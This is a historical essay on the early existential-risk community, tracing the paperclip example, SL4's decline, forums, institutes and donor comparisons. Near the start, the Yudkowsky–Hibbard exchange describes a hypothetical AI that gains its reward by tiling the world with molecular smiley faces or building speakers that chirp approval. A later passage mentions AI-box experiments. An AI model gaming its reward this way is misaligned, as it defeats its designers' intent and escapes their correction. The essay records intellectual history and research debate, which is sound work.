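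The earliest known public mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to Extropians on 11 March 2003. He mentioned in passing an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, without explaining the idea or presenting it as new. Bostrom used the example in a paper on the ethics of AI for a conference in Baden-Baden that ended on 2 August, and the paper was on his website by 5 August. It cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky's message came almost five months before the conference, but Bostrom had probably written much of the paper before then, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom was a guest in SL4's chat room that September.

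By June 2004 people on SL4 treated the paperclips as familiar. That December Justin Corwin, who was trying to interest investors in AI, posted an essay on its economic value, meant to express "what AI is likely to actually do for us". After "actually do" Yudkowsky inserted "Turn the solar system into paperclips", and after "for us" he wrote that this part would take a little more work. He objected that Corwin had left out self-improvement, which might leave no profitable decade between weak AI and overwhelming AI.

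He also criticised Corwin for repeating his doubts at every step. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be powerful enough to remake the world, and that three consequences are certain if it is. The chance of all three is then 80%. Someone who applies the same doubt to each consequence gets 0.8³, or 51%, and will prepare too little.

By 2006 Yudkowsky was also using an example similar to the paperclips. In a draft chapter he circulated that year for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he criticised Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build AIs that recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied on SL4 and three other lists that this was inconsistent, because a machine clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley from a person.

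Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell a smiley face from a human smile, but asked which it would count as a smile. Suppose a machine is trained on photographs of smiling people as good examples, and dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones. If it later meets a smiley face, which wasn't in the training set, nothing in the new picture determines which group it belongs to, and a more intelligent machine can't find information that isn't there. Hibbard answered that the machine could learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. But Yudkowsky had already raised the same difficulty about agreement, noting that the machine might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

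Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, since Hibbard's answer depends on the machine already understanding "agreement" in the intended way. Hibbard had a fairer complaint about Yudkowsky's decision to criticise the 2001 passage, because in 2004 he had published a revised scheme in which the machine would keep learning to recognise people's emotions. Yudkowsky kept the passage because outsiders could follow it more easily, but promised a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal.

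Accounts of the paperclip example's origin and meaning were still changing long after that. The older LessWrong wiki credits Bostrom's 2003 paper. The later entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, at one point credited "conversations" between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but its edit history shows that an editor replaced these with a mention by Yudkowsky on Extropians. Bostrom had written of well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the machine's goals. Yudkowsky later said he had meant that the programmers choose another goal entirely, but the machine's internal workings settle on one that looks arbitrary to people. His 2003 message is too brief to confirm this. In 2023 he offered $200 for an earlier message he remembered sending, but nobody seems to have found it.

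### Why the discussion left email

SL4 had been declining for years by 2011. The early member remembers it dying down after a couple of years, when the regulars moved to live chat. Another reader remembered plenty of good discussion there until Overcoming Bias started in late 2006. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky withdrew because he had failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability based on evidence. The same page dates the list to "around 2001", but subscribers were discussing Bill Joy on it in March 2000, so it must have started earlier. The page adds that some of the first users of LessWrong, the forum that replaced SL4, came from the list.

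On 13 March 2011, a subscriber known as gwern proposed formally closing SL4 and got a mixed and muted response. He followed up with figures showing that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times more active, waited for more discussion, and then unsubscribed, saying the list had carried only spam since his last email. In October, Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Online Community Aging* (2011) still included SL4 among four declining lists that had a little activity. SL4 stopped accepting new posts around this time, after about 21,000 messages, or about five a day on average.

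One LessWrong user said he commented on Overcoming Bias instead of SL4 because of a trivial inconvenience, LessWrong's term for a small obstacle that stops far more people than it should. People had to subscribe to follow SL4 by email, and although he didn't mind, he believed many of his potential readers would. Wei Dai also moved to the web. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his posts to Extropians from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and to LessWrong from 2009.

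Gwern thought SL4's worst problems were repetition, too few links and a lack of moderation, rather than the need to subscribe. The complaint about moderation is surprising because the list advertised moderators it called "snipers", though perhaps they seldom intervened. His explanation is about what wore down people who had joined, whereas the need to subscribe concerns readers who never did.

A web forum reduced both problems. Anyone could read a LessWrong discussion from a link, and a writer could link to an earlier post instead of repeating it. Readers' votes also did some of the moderating that SL4 had left to a few people. One LessWrong user quoted SL4's strict rules with approval and thought the forum had inherited its high standards from them. Another replied that discussion on SL4 had been significantly worse, though he admitted he hadn't allowed for differences in subject. A third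 suspected that voting made the difference. These are only impressions, but they give some reason to doubt that strict rules had made SL4 a good list.

Email did have one advantage over forums, as Kaufman pointed out. Messages keep arriving in people's inboxes after they have stopped paying attention, so an interesting one can revive a quiet list, while a forum's former users have to decide to come back. By 2011, though, people mostly posted their interesting messages elsewhere.

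When gwern announced on LessWrong that he wanted SL4 closed, the old members who replied were more concerned about the archive than the list. One remembered Corwin's reports of his AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. This member didn't mind an end to new posts, but he wanted to keep linking to individual messages. He also said Dai's writing was especially hard to find because Dai had spread it across five lists and forums. Gwern considered compiling a "best of SL4" to spare readers the repetition, but didn't promise to.

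## Looking further: smaller forums and new institutes

Someone worried mainly about nuclear war or climate change might well have looked beyond LessWrong and the old mailing lists to several other places, though most were small.

### A proposal for one central forum

On 26 October 2011 Alexei Turchin, who had co-written a Russian book on immortality and global catastrophe the year before, posted *[MORESAFE] Starting global risk discussion* on LessWrong. The idea came from conversations at the Singularity Summit with the risk researcher Seth Baum and others. Turchin complained that existential risk had no accepted central place for discussion, so researchers' efforts were "scattered and lost in noise".

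Among the candidates he reviewed, FHI had excellent articles but nowhere for people to meet online. LessWrong wasn't dedicated to the subject, and he thought nuclear war, climate change and many other risks fell outside its main theme. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, had a blog and a mailing list but no open forum, and it gave a lot of space to star travel. The Immortality Institute, a life-extension group, had a subforum on global risks, but he didn't consider it professional. A popular blog called The Extinction Protocol was full of scaremongering, mostly about earthquakes and floods. He listed a mailing list run by the sociologist James Hughes without comment, and dismissed several one-person organisations whose websites nobody read.

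Turchin argued that human intelligence evolved to keep individuals and small groups alive, not technological civilisations, and that people find errors better together. Anyone would be able to post on his forum, but strict moderators would keep out general talk about Barack Obama or poverty. They would sort claims into strict science, hypotheses and unprovable claims, with a separate section for debunking stories such as the claim that an imaginary planet, Nibiru, would hit the Earth. The site would also have a wiki and a complete library of writing on existential risk. A small board of unpaid experts, with no leader, would be responsible for the content. His model was FluTrackers, a website about influenza. He also wanted to ban technical details that terrorists could use, especially in biology, as Baum had suggested.

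Several replies were about the name, since "more safe" should be "safer". One reader linked to an *xkcd* comic in which people try to replace fourteen competing standards with a universal one and end up with fifteen. A more encouraging reader thought that a forum, a bibliography and perhaps a wiki would be useful, but advised Turchin to list the existing groups and try to get them to join.

Another reader thought the ban on technical details didn't go far enough, because discussing a risk at all might draw terrorists' attention to it. Someone answered that terrorists don't generally want to destroy humanity. The next commenter agreed, but wondered whether a group like the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement might one day decide that extinction should be mandatory. Almost no terrorists want to destroy humanity, but one who did might be able to do it with an engineered plague.

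Not much came of the proposal, which has 7 points and 11 comments in LessWrong's 2011 listing. Turchin had promised a series under the "moresafe" label and invited others to contribute. The next day he posted *[MORESAFE] Prevention of the global catastrophe and human values*, a loose essay on instinct and world government. He suggested that a vision of immortal people in a galactic civilisation might motivate the public to prevent catastrophes. The post's score fell to −10, and no other title in the listing up to 1 November has the label.

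The subject was at most part of the problem. On the same day, David Althaus got 36 points for a post on Vasili Arkhipov Day, named after the Soviet officer who refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962. So LessWrong's readers welcomed discussion of nuclear war, and Turchin had somewhat overstated how narrow the site was.

### Lifeboat and Hughes's mailing list

Turchin's verdict on the Lifeboat Foundation looks fair. In November 2010, a writer in the foundation's archive warned that North Korea was trying to make a weapon from bird flu that could kill most of humanity. The evidence was an article on WorldNetDaily, an American site known for conspiracy theories. Another contributor to the foundation's blog offered ten personal examples of a "spirit of anti-progress". In *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, a set of slides from about 2014, Krakovna classed the foundation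 as less active and called its recent papers "few and irrelevant". Still, it gave people somewhere to publish. Turchin himself published *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019* on the blog eight years after his proposal.

The Immortality Institute belonged to the same circle as the larger groups. In 2008 it co-sponsored Convergence 08, a futurist gathering in California, with the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and several others.

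Hughes ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom then chaired. He edited its newsletter, and the July 2008 issue, *EMERGENCE* (2008), gives the titles of twelve messages from his existential-risks list. The messages include two sets of reports on FHI's conference that month, an international plan for reducing disaster risk, an economist's work on extreme climate change, a pandemic game, and a warning that the United States wasn't ready for an asteroid. None of the titles mentions AI. The sample is small and dates from three years before Turchin's post, and most of it seems to be shared news rather than argument. But a reader interested in the full range of risks would have found more here than on SL4.

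### Felicifia and the question of whether extinction is bad

Turchin didn't mention the utilitarian forum Felicifia, even though Baum had created its first version in 2006. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's happiness. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper opened a new version in 2008, and contributors included Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *felicifia a utilitarianism forum* pointed to Felicifia's section on superhuman AI and existential risk, where members were debating whether the Singularity Institute was the best charity to support.

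On 21 September 2011, a member called Recumbent tried to settle that kind of question with a spreadsheet. *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* (Recumbent, 2011) describes seven years of looking for the most important cause. Working on global poverty had seemed about a hundred times more cost-effective than working on climate change, and existential risk now seemed better still. For disasters with little direct evidence, Recumbent assumed that the value of extra work rises with the expected damage and falls with the effort people already put in.

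Extinction outweighs everything else in such a calculation. Recumbent allowed a 1% chance that minds would come to run on computers and a 10% chance that civilisation would capture most of the sun's energy. Even so, the expected number of future minds was at least 10³⁰, a hundred trillion times the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's example. By this calculation, the best causes were preventing disasters in physics experiments, work on the singularity, and stopping runaway nanomachines and very large asteroids. Taken literally, the figures meant people should spend more than the entire economy on these causes. Recumbent admitted this was a problem, and expected the returns to fall as spending rose.

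Recumbent thought the conclusions would hold as long as the analysis was wrong by less than a factor of ten billion. However, the spreadsheet had a special colour for numbers that were more uncertain than that. Another member, rehoot, found some of the estimates arbitrary and suggested giving high, medium and low values for each. Recumbent liked the idea but replied that many people thought these disasters impossible, so the low value would be zero, which wasn't very helpful. It would have helped a donor, though, by showing that the ranking depends on whether one thinks the disaster is possible.

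The members also disagreed about whether extinction would be bad. Negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness, so an empty world has some appeal to them. Recumbent argued that even they should want humanity to survive if some civilisation will probably colonise the galaxy anyway and ours would cause less suffering than most. Brian Tomasik, a regular, was doubtful. He thought humans might reduce the suffering of wild animals, but were also more likely than other civilisations to create new minds that can suffer, and to torture one another in wars. A machine that made only paperclips, which had been the standard example of a catastrophe on SL4, probably wouldn't need sentient minds and so might be the lesser evil.

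Five days after the spreadsheet, *Existential risk survey study* (Östman, 2011) presented a draft survey of what the public thought about extinction. Östman and Aron Vallinder planned to give it to about 400 people online. Forum members gave useful criticism. One objected that the questions assumed preventing extinction is good, and another suggested asking people directly, so the next draft included a question on how good or bad extinction would be. Östman also replaced foreign aid with disaster relief as the comparison, after a member pointed out that many people don't think foreign aid is good. He asked whether respondents had "frequently had heart attacks while watching TV" to identify those who weren't reading the questions.

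A member called Pat then criticised the answer options, which ran from 0–20% up to 80–100%. Pat expected such ranges to push people's estimates upwards and preferred to ask for a percentage. The ranges were also so coarse that someone who agreed with FHI's conference guests on a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million.

Östman posted what he thought was the last version on 25 October, the day before Turchin's proposal. A year later, Carey (2012) gave up running the Felicifia forum in *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close*. According to *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, most of Felicifia's discussions moved to Facebook and other venues in 2012.

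### Two new institutes

In 2011 Baum also founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) with Tony Barrett. They had met in December 2010 at the Society for Risk Analysis's annual meeting in Salt Lake City, where Baum chaired a session on assessing global catastrophic risks. GCRI was a think tank without a central office, and its people were mostly in New York, San Francisco and Washington. It describes its role as connecting scholars with people who deal with risk in government and industry. Its founders came to the subject from professional risk analysis, whereas Bostrom had come from philosophy and Yudkowsky from AI.

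Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) widened the subject by studying how catastrophes affect one another. One of the papers in Krakovna's slides is about a "double catastrophe". Suppose people cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, and then a war or a plague stops the spraying. Temperatures would rise quickly, just when the survivors were least able to cope. An analyst who studied climate, war and disease separately would miss this. Other GCRI papers covered accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and the use of international law to control new technologies.

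The institute's name is a little misleading because the institute concentrates on catastrophes that could cause "major permanent harm" (Baum, 2015), which is close to existential risk as Bostrom defined it. GCRI has stayed small, and its 2024 report describes its smallest team ever. Baum (2026) still lists himself as executive director.

Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012. In Krakovna's summary, the centre was to cover AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, global warming and the fragility of networks. It planned to bring leading researchers from each of these fields together with one another and with people from industry, so it might reach scientists who would never have read LessWrong.

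For its first two years the centre was mostly a plan. In 2012 it had famous names attached but little to read or join. In July 2013, *Organization Directory* (Barrett, Baum and colleagues, 2013) still listed it as a project that aimed to establish a research centre. That September it had a board and one employee, whom it shared with FHI, and was applying for grants to hire full-time staff, according to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). It held its first public lecture on 26 February 2014.

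### Older organisations that used other words

Other people had worked on many of these dangers for decades without calling them existential risks. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had run its Doomsday Clock since 1947, and the Pugwash Conferences brought scientists and policy experts together to discuss nuclear weapons. A centre in the American hospital group UPMC studied catastrophic outbreaks, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology studied the worst uses of tiny machines. The B612 Foundation wanted to launch a privately funded spacecraft to study the danger from asteroids.

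Some of this work was far better funded than general work on global catastrophic risk. GiveWell (2014) put the combined budgets of the groups doing that general work at "a few million dollars a year". The venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins started a $200 million fund for biodefence and pandemic prevention in 2006, and governments were spending billions a year on nuclear weapons policy.

Shulman told GiveWell that most of these specialists worked on global catastrophes but not typically on existential risk. Researchers had estimated the chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth, for example, but rarely the chance that the impact would wipe out humanity. The chance of extinction matters most to anyone who accepts Parfit's argument about the last 1% of people.

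The vocabulary also made the older work hard to find. In a conversation with Holden Karnofsky published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Yudkowsky realised he had looked for Karnofsky's views under "existential risk" when he should have searched for "global catastrophic risk". A newcomer could easily have made the same mistake.

### Four directories

In the LessWrong discussion *Existential risks open thread*, someone proposed listing every existential risk and ranking the ways to reduce them by cost-effectiveness. A commenter replied that one obstacle was the lack of information about organisations in the field. Between 2012 and 2016, people compiled at least four directories, with very different ideas of what to include.

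| Directory | What counted | A consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GCRI, 2012–13 | Any work on a global catastrophic risk | The US Department of Defense was in |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2014 | Work on several such risks | The Singularity Institute was out |
| Andrew Critch, 2015 | A focus on extinction, among groups he had met | GCRI was out |
| Turchin, 2016 | Any active group that wanted to prevent such risks | Some individual bloggers were in |

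GCRI's list was the longest, with 117 organisations in December 2012 and 131 the following July. In *New Organization Directory Resource*, Baum credits his colleague Tim Maher with merging several earlier lists and writing most of the descriptions. People used the directory to look for jobs and contacts. GCRI's *Organization Directory Updates* also calls it "Exhibit A" against the "myth" that hardly anyone cared about the subject.

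The long list of organizations is rather weak evidence that many people studied existential risk as a whole. It includes the Department of Defense, a seed vault in the Arctic and a society for discussing Latin American affairs. Shulman could name only five groups that explicitly worked on existential risk: FHI, GCRI, the Cambridge centre, the renamed Singularity Institute and Hughes's IEET. Plenty of people worked on the separate dangers, but very few studied them together.

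*Organisations working on multiple global catastrophic risks* (Armstrong, 2014) lists nineteen groups, which Armstrong, an FHI researcher, found from his own knowledge, Google searches and links on other sites. He included only groups that worked on more than one risk. That excluded the World Health Organization, which worked only on pandemics, and presumably the Singularity Institute, which worked only on AI. The risks included poverty, which Armstrong told a reader was there "for complicated reasons that aren't all that interesting". The Lifeboat Foundation is on the list, but he warned that he wasn't vouching for the quality of any group.

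Critch, a former stock trader, spent seven weeks visiting groups in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and described seven of them in *The 2015 x-risk ecosystem* (2015). The Cambridge centre, FHI and the new Future of Life Institute had each received grants of 5 to 10 million that year, and had more trouble finding staff than money. He left out GCRI, whose publications he found interesting, because he hadn't had much contact with it and it had no office to visit. His selection therefore partly reflects where he went and whom he knew. He said he had some influence with two of the groups, and he had taken a job at one of them.

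Turchin thought Critch's map was the most beautiful and useful so far, but objected that it ignored groups with a different view of what the risks were. He meant his own map, which LessWrong's 2016 listing dates to 7 October, to include them. In *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, he also noted that many links in GCRI's directory had already stopped working. A commenter who liked the map added a minor correction, that the Foundational Research Institute worked on the related problem of preventing suffering on an astronomical scale rather than on existential risks in general.

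While making the map, Turchin noticed that small organisations sought out FHI and the renamed Singularity Institute but tended to ignore one another. Each seemed to want to be the one to present the solution to governments. Five years after his proposal on LessWrong, he wrote that the community still lacked a united forum, a wiki and a scientific journal. He planned to write a wiki page for every danger on another of his maps, *a map typology of human extinction risks*. The library came closest to existing. The Cambridge centre later built TERRA, a bibliography of existential risk, using a commercial database of academic papers.

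## Matching a question, a paper or a donation to a venue

By late 2011 a newcomer could choose from about half a dozen places to take a question about existential risk. They overlapped a good deal but differed in their criteria for relevance and their ways of judging quality.

| Venue | Risks | Form | Who could take part | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | All existential risks, plus human enhancement and methods of reasoning | Papers, books, academic conferences | Staff, associates and a few visitors | Peer review and university appointment panels |
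| Singularity Institute | AI | Papers, the Summit, camps | Ticket buyers, volunteers, and fellows the staff chose | Mostly the staff's own judgement |
| LessWrong | Any, but mostly AI | Posts and comments | Anyone | Readers' votes and a few editors |
| Overcoming Bias | Whatever interested Hanson | Blog posts | Anyone, in short comments | Hanson's judgement |
| Extropians' successor list | Any, among many other subjects | Email | Any subscriber | Other members' replies |
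| SL4 | Superintelligent AI | Email | Any subscriber, though hardly anyone posted | Moderators |
| Felicifia | Any, compared with other good causes | Forum posts | Anyone | Other members' criticism |

### Five questions and where they fitted

Nuclear winter is the cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Anyone who wanted to know whether it would happen needed to ask climate scientists, who were arguing about it in *Nature*. Alan Robock wrote there in 2011 that the idea had faced no real scientific debate. Seitz (2011), in *Nuclear winter was and is debatable*, replied that the famous 1983 forecast came from a one-dimensional model that overestimated the smoke.

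FHI and LessWrong were the places to ask whether a nuclear winter could end humanity, a question that would have been off topic on SL4. In March 2012 a LessWrong user posted *[LINK] Nuclear winter*, a link to an Oxford ethics blog. An early commenter noted that the nuclear winter researchers thought the cold itself very unlikely to kill everyone, since our ancestors had survived ice ages and supervolcanoes. The poster then explained that the danger was a collapse into small, scattered groups that might never rebuild. Another reader put the chance of a permanent collapse after a nuclear winter at between 1% and 10%, but still thought people should work on other risks because governments already took nuclear war seriously.

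Much of the rest of the thread was amateur physics. A sceptic argued that a huge Australian bush fire had released more energy than all the world's bombs could, without causing a winter. Others answered that the bombs would only start the fires, and that smoke from burning cities would cause the winter because it is blacker than forest smoke, so the sun heats it and it rises higher. Partway through, the sceptic multiplied his figure for the heat from each square metre of bush by ten. His numbers still gave less energy for the fire (5 × 10¹⁹ joules) than for the bombs (8 × 10¹⁹ joules), though he considered the figure for the bombs much too high. One person explaining the smoke admitted he didn't have the background to say whether a burning city was worse than a forest fire. A newcomer would have got a quick, sensible answer about extinction, but the long discussion of the climate that followed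 was unreliable.

An idea about keeping a self-improving AI's goals stable belonged on LessWrong or with the Singularity Institute's researchers. Felicifia's members were more interested in which causes to support than in how to build anything. Yudkowsky told John Baez in their 2011 interview that about 95% of the difficulty would be in working out which theorem was true and worth proving, so even a clearer statement of the problem was useful. Paul Christiano posted one on LessWrong on 10 December 2011. It has 33 points but only nine comments, compared with 124 comments on Muehlhauser's video answers, posted the same day. Readers seem to have been more willing to vote for technical work than to criticise it.

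An author who wanted criticism from people building AI could try a workshop. One of Sandberg's co-authors reported in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* that their paper on brain emulation had gone to a 2011 workshop on the future of AI, and to audiences at FHI and San Diego State University. Publication in a journal was less likely. In the same thread, a sceptic promised the Singularity Institute $20 for every peer-reviewed technical paper on the design of Friendly AI, and doubted he would have to pay once in the next fifty years.

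A question about how our own survival biases estimates of risk was closest to the work of FHI, which had just published *Anthropic Shadow*. Someone with a finished paper could send it to *Risk Analysis*, as FHI's researchers had, while a less developed idea suited LessWrong, where biased evidence was a central topic. A June 2011 LessWrong post on model uncertainty has 155 comments. The Singularity Institute was a poor fit because the record of past disasters is little help in designing an AI.

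The likely response on LessWrong was more reasoning of the same kind. For example, a commenter in *New xrisk organization at Cambridge University* started from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many planets. One explanation is a "Great Filter", a step that almost no species gets past. The commenter argued that if the filter is still ahead of us, other species probably noticed the same paradox and died out anyway. The danger may then be so hard to spot that it surprises even species that are looking for it. The argument is clever, but it depends on the filter being ahead of us, and nobody knew whether it was.

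FHI later took the subject further. Sandberg reports that researchers applied the anthropic shadow to nuclear war, and that in 2019 three of his colleagues used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. They made a strong case that most of the risk comes from people.

Engineered pandemics were in the news at the end of 2011 because two research teams had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread between mammals. LessWrong users had recently picked engineered pandemics as the risk they feared most, but the news got a cool reception there. The user who posted an article about it in *[LINK] Scientists create mammalian H5N1* added no commentary, explaining that anything he had to say would be "obvious or stupid or both". The first person to reply called the virus "extremely unlikely to be an existential risk" and said that laboratories took extremely good precautions,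 but also called the ease of the work "pretty horrifying", since ferrets catch flu much as people do.

The specialists were more alarmed. In *Man Made H5N1*, a member of FluTrackers, the influenza site that Turchin wanted to copy, posted part of an article from 16 December. In it, three biosecurity specialists argued that scientists should not deliberately make bird flu highly transmissible in humans, because the risks outweighed the benefits. Four days later, the US government's biosecurity advisory board released its decision on the two teams' papers. Garrett (2011) explained in *Guest Post*, written for readers of the Council on Foreign Relations, that the board wanted journals to leave out certain details of the method, a request no such board had made before. Turchin had proposed a similar rule for his forum less than two months earlier.

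The LessWrong reply and the specialists could both have been right, because a virus that can't kill everyone can still be far too dangerous to make. Someone worried about millions of deaths needed the biosecurity journals and FluTrackers. LessWrong or FHI was a better place to ask whether a virus could cause extinction, but that was the wrong question for most practical purposes. The Singularity Institute had nothing to offer on either question.

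Someone with a general interest in radical technology would probably have been happiest on the Extropians' successor list, where life extension, space and politics were all welcome. LessWrong was less tolerant of news. In December 2011 a user posted a link about a NASA telescope confirming a planet in another star's habitable zone, and the post's score is −9. A puzzle with an ethical side did better two days later, when another user asked whether running several computer copies of a person amounts to extra life and drew 54 comments. FHI was also a good source for this reader. The long technical "roadmap" for copying a human brain into a computer, which Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a 2007 workshop, was one of FHI's most cited works of the period. A reader who cared mainly about ageing would have done better with the SENS Foundation or the Methuselah Foundation, which worked on it directly.

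### FHI or the Singularity Institute: where to give

On 25 September 2011, Kaj_Sotala tried to decide which of the two organisations made better use of his donations. He counted only concrete results from 2008 to 2010 and left out things like successful fundraising and new staff.

| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 22 highlighted journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15 papers, and the Sequences (about a million words) |
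| Citations | 35, leaving out one much-cited article on enhancement | 1 |
| Public reach | 95 talks and about 100 media appearances | Fewer of both, but LessWrong had over a million visitors |
| Other work | Advice to 23 groups or events, including the UK Home Office | Yearly Summits and 27 visiting fellows |
| Income | About $711,000 in 2008–09 | $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 |

The two organisations' incomes for 2009 were close enough for a fairly even comparison, and both had about three paid people for much of the period. Kaj_Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", but added that it was less tightly focused on AI.

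Several commenters thought it was a mistake to treat FHI and the institute as competitors, because they did different jobs. FHI had Oxford's prestige and could publish in academic journals, while the institute was free to try odd projects like a Harry Potter story. One reader suspected that citations looked important only because they are easier to count than converts. Another pointed out that visiting fellows are an input, since they would be counted even if they had done no work.

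David Althaus also tried to work out where FHI's money went. He estimated the salaries at £180,000 out of a budget of about £460,000, which left £280,000 unexplained. Carl Shulman answered that FHI had to pay the university for its offices and services, and also had to cover conferences, travel and pensions. Donors would have helped pay for these too, since Shulman's figure of $200,000 for a two-year post included them. A year of an FHI researcher's time therefore cost $100,000, about twice the average salary at the Singularity Institute, though most of the institute's staff weren't doing research. A donor worried that FHI would study something else could fund a post specifically on machine intelligence, but would have to provide the whole $200,000.

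Small donors outside Britain could have trouble giving to FHI. One American reader found that only people in Britain seemed able to donate directly. From the United States, he would have had to give to a separate organisation and write in that the money was for FHI. He wasn't confident FHI would receive it, so he left his existing donations as they were. The Singularity Institute accepted cheques, credit cards and PayPal.

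*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* estimates how many lives papers about AI safety would save per dollar, but whether the estimate justifies giving at all depends almost entirely on the assumed 10% risk from AI. The paper's assumptions imply 21 lives per dollar, though the writer miscalculated this as a little over two. He was suspicious even of that number, but thought it would have to be divided by at least a thousand before giving stopped being an extraordinarily good deal, and he couldn't find a reason to reduce it that much. Dividing the correct figure by a thousand would still mean saving a life for about $48. A commenter made a more damaging objection when he asked where the 10% had come from and proposed 0.000001% instead, which makes the estimate ten million times smaller, or one life for about $480,000. Neither man gave evidence for his percentage.

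The calculation was also no reason to prefer the Singularity Institute. One commenter explained that a couple of workshop participants had drafted the model and the institute didn't endorse it. Another, who had discussed it at the workshop, thought it made safety look too easy, because competition would favour reckless projects over careful ones. He added that the same assumptions would overstate the chances of the institute's own plan for a small team to build a Friendly AI.

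In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a long LessWrong argument from 2010, Yudkowsky said an undecided donor should not split the money. A small gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar will do, so all of it should go wherever the expected benefit per dollar is highest. His argument is correct for a donor who cares only about results and can make the estimate. A reader of Sotala's comparison gave a practical reason to split anyway: people who find the choice too hard may put off giving or never give.

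By January 2012 donors had more organisations to choose from. In *New xrisk organizations*, someone asked which of them deserved his money, and said that Sotala's post pointed "very weakly" towards FHI. An adviser replied that a donation to either FHI or the Singularity Institute would probably reduce risk the most, because the others didn't exist yet or had little record. This was reasonable advice, but it was a guess with hardly any argument behind it, and the adviser declined to say more. The person asking had already noticed that the people best placed to compare these organisations probably worked in them.

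### Shared people, mostly separate money

Agreement among these venues was less impressive than it looked. The same thread named four organisations: FHI and a programme on future technology, both at Oxford; the Singularity Institute; and a Californian group called Leverage Research. Bostrom directed both Oxford organisations. Leverage consisted of people who had worked at the Singularity Institute, been its visiting fellows or had a lot of contact with it. The four therefore belonged to two groups of people, which the adviser said already coordinated "quite a bit".

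These groups also overlapped. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conferences in 2008 and 2011, and Shulman wrote papers with FHI's staff. FHI and the Singularity Institute both claimed credit for LessWrong, although FHI's part was mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias. The new Cambridge centre drew on the same people. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a major donor to the Singularity Institute. A 2013 list of the centre's outside advisers, copied to FluTrackers in *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, includes Bostrom and two former Summit speakers, David Chalmers and Max Tegmark.

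Some of the apparent outsiders were part of the field. *X-Risk Roll Call*, a LessWrong list of people in the field and their degrees, includes Sotala, who had compared the two organisations, and James Miller, an economist who had spoken up as an academic who believed in the institute's research.

The sponsors overlapped much less. Sandberg estimates that between 2005 and 2016, 60% of FHI's money came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. The Singularity Institute depended on technology investors and its own supporters. In 2011, neither organisation had an obvious financial reason to agree with the other, and they competed for some of the same small donors. This changed when Open Philanthropy, which was also funding the renamed Singularity Institute, became FHI's most important funder, giving it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

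Agreement between two groups is weaker evidence when they share people. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. He then hears that a thoughtful group believes it is, and judges that a group would be three times as likely to believe this if it were true as if it were false. His odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second group reached the same view independently, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the second group got the idea from the first, its agreement adds nothing and he should stay at 25%. The real case was somewhere in between, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had each thought hard about the problem but had also been reading each other since the 1990s.

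Baez worried about this more generally. Introducing his 2011 interview with Yudkowsky, he wrote that people with different visions of the future do most of their serious thinking among those who already agree with them, and that each group ends up more confident than an outsider would find reasonable. He meant environmentalists as much as believers in the singularity. The commenter who wrote about the Great Filter worried similarly about Bostrom's role at Cambridge, because if the same few people helped run every organisation, they might all focus on the first risks they had thought of and overlook the rest.

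In an interview with GiveWell (2011), a representative of the Singularity Institute said that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the idea, and became a donor when he couldn't find one. This is better evidence than an endorsement from a friend, because he was looking for reasons to say no. But when Karnofsky talked to AI researchers there two years later, he found that most had never taken an interest. People who haven't thought about an argument can't supply a good rebuttal, so Tallinn's search is weaker evidence than it seems. In their published exchange, Tallinn told Karnofsky that he had limited knowledge of the institute's research and valued it mostly for pointing out the problem.

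Disagreement within the circle was more informative. One donor in the 2010 argument, who had paid more than 3% of the Singularity Institute's costs that year, said he might change his mind if Bostrom and FHI came out against the institute. FHI never did. But Hanson, an FHI associate, had spent weeks in 2008 arguing against Yudkowsky's account of the intelligence explosion, and any donor could read both sides for free.

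## Finding and dating the record today

Most writing on existential risk from around 2011 is still online and free to read, though often not where it first appeared. FHI has closed, the Singularity Institute has changed its name, and some surviving pages now show a different name or date from the original.

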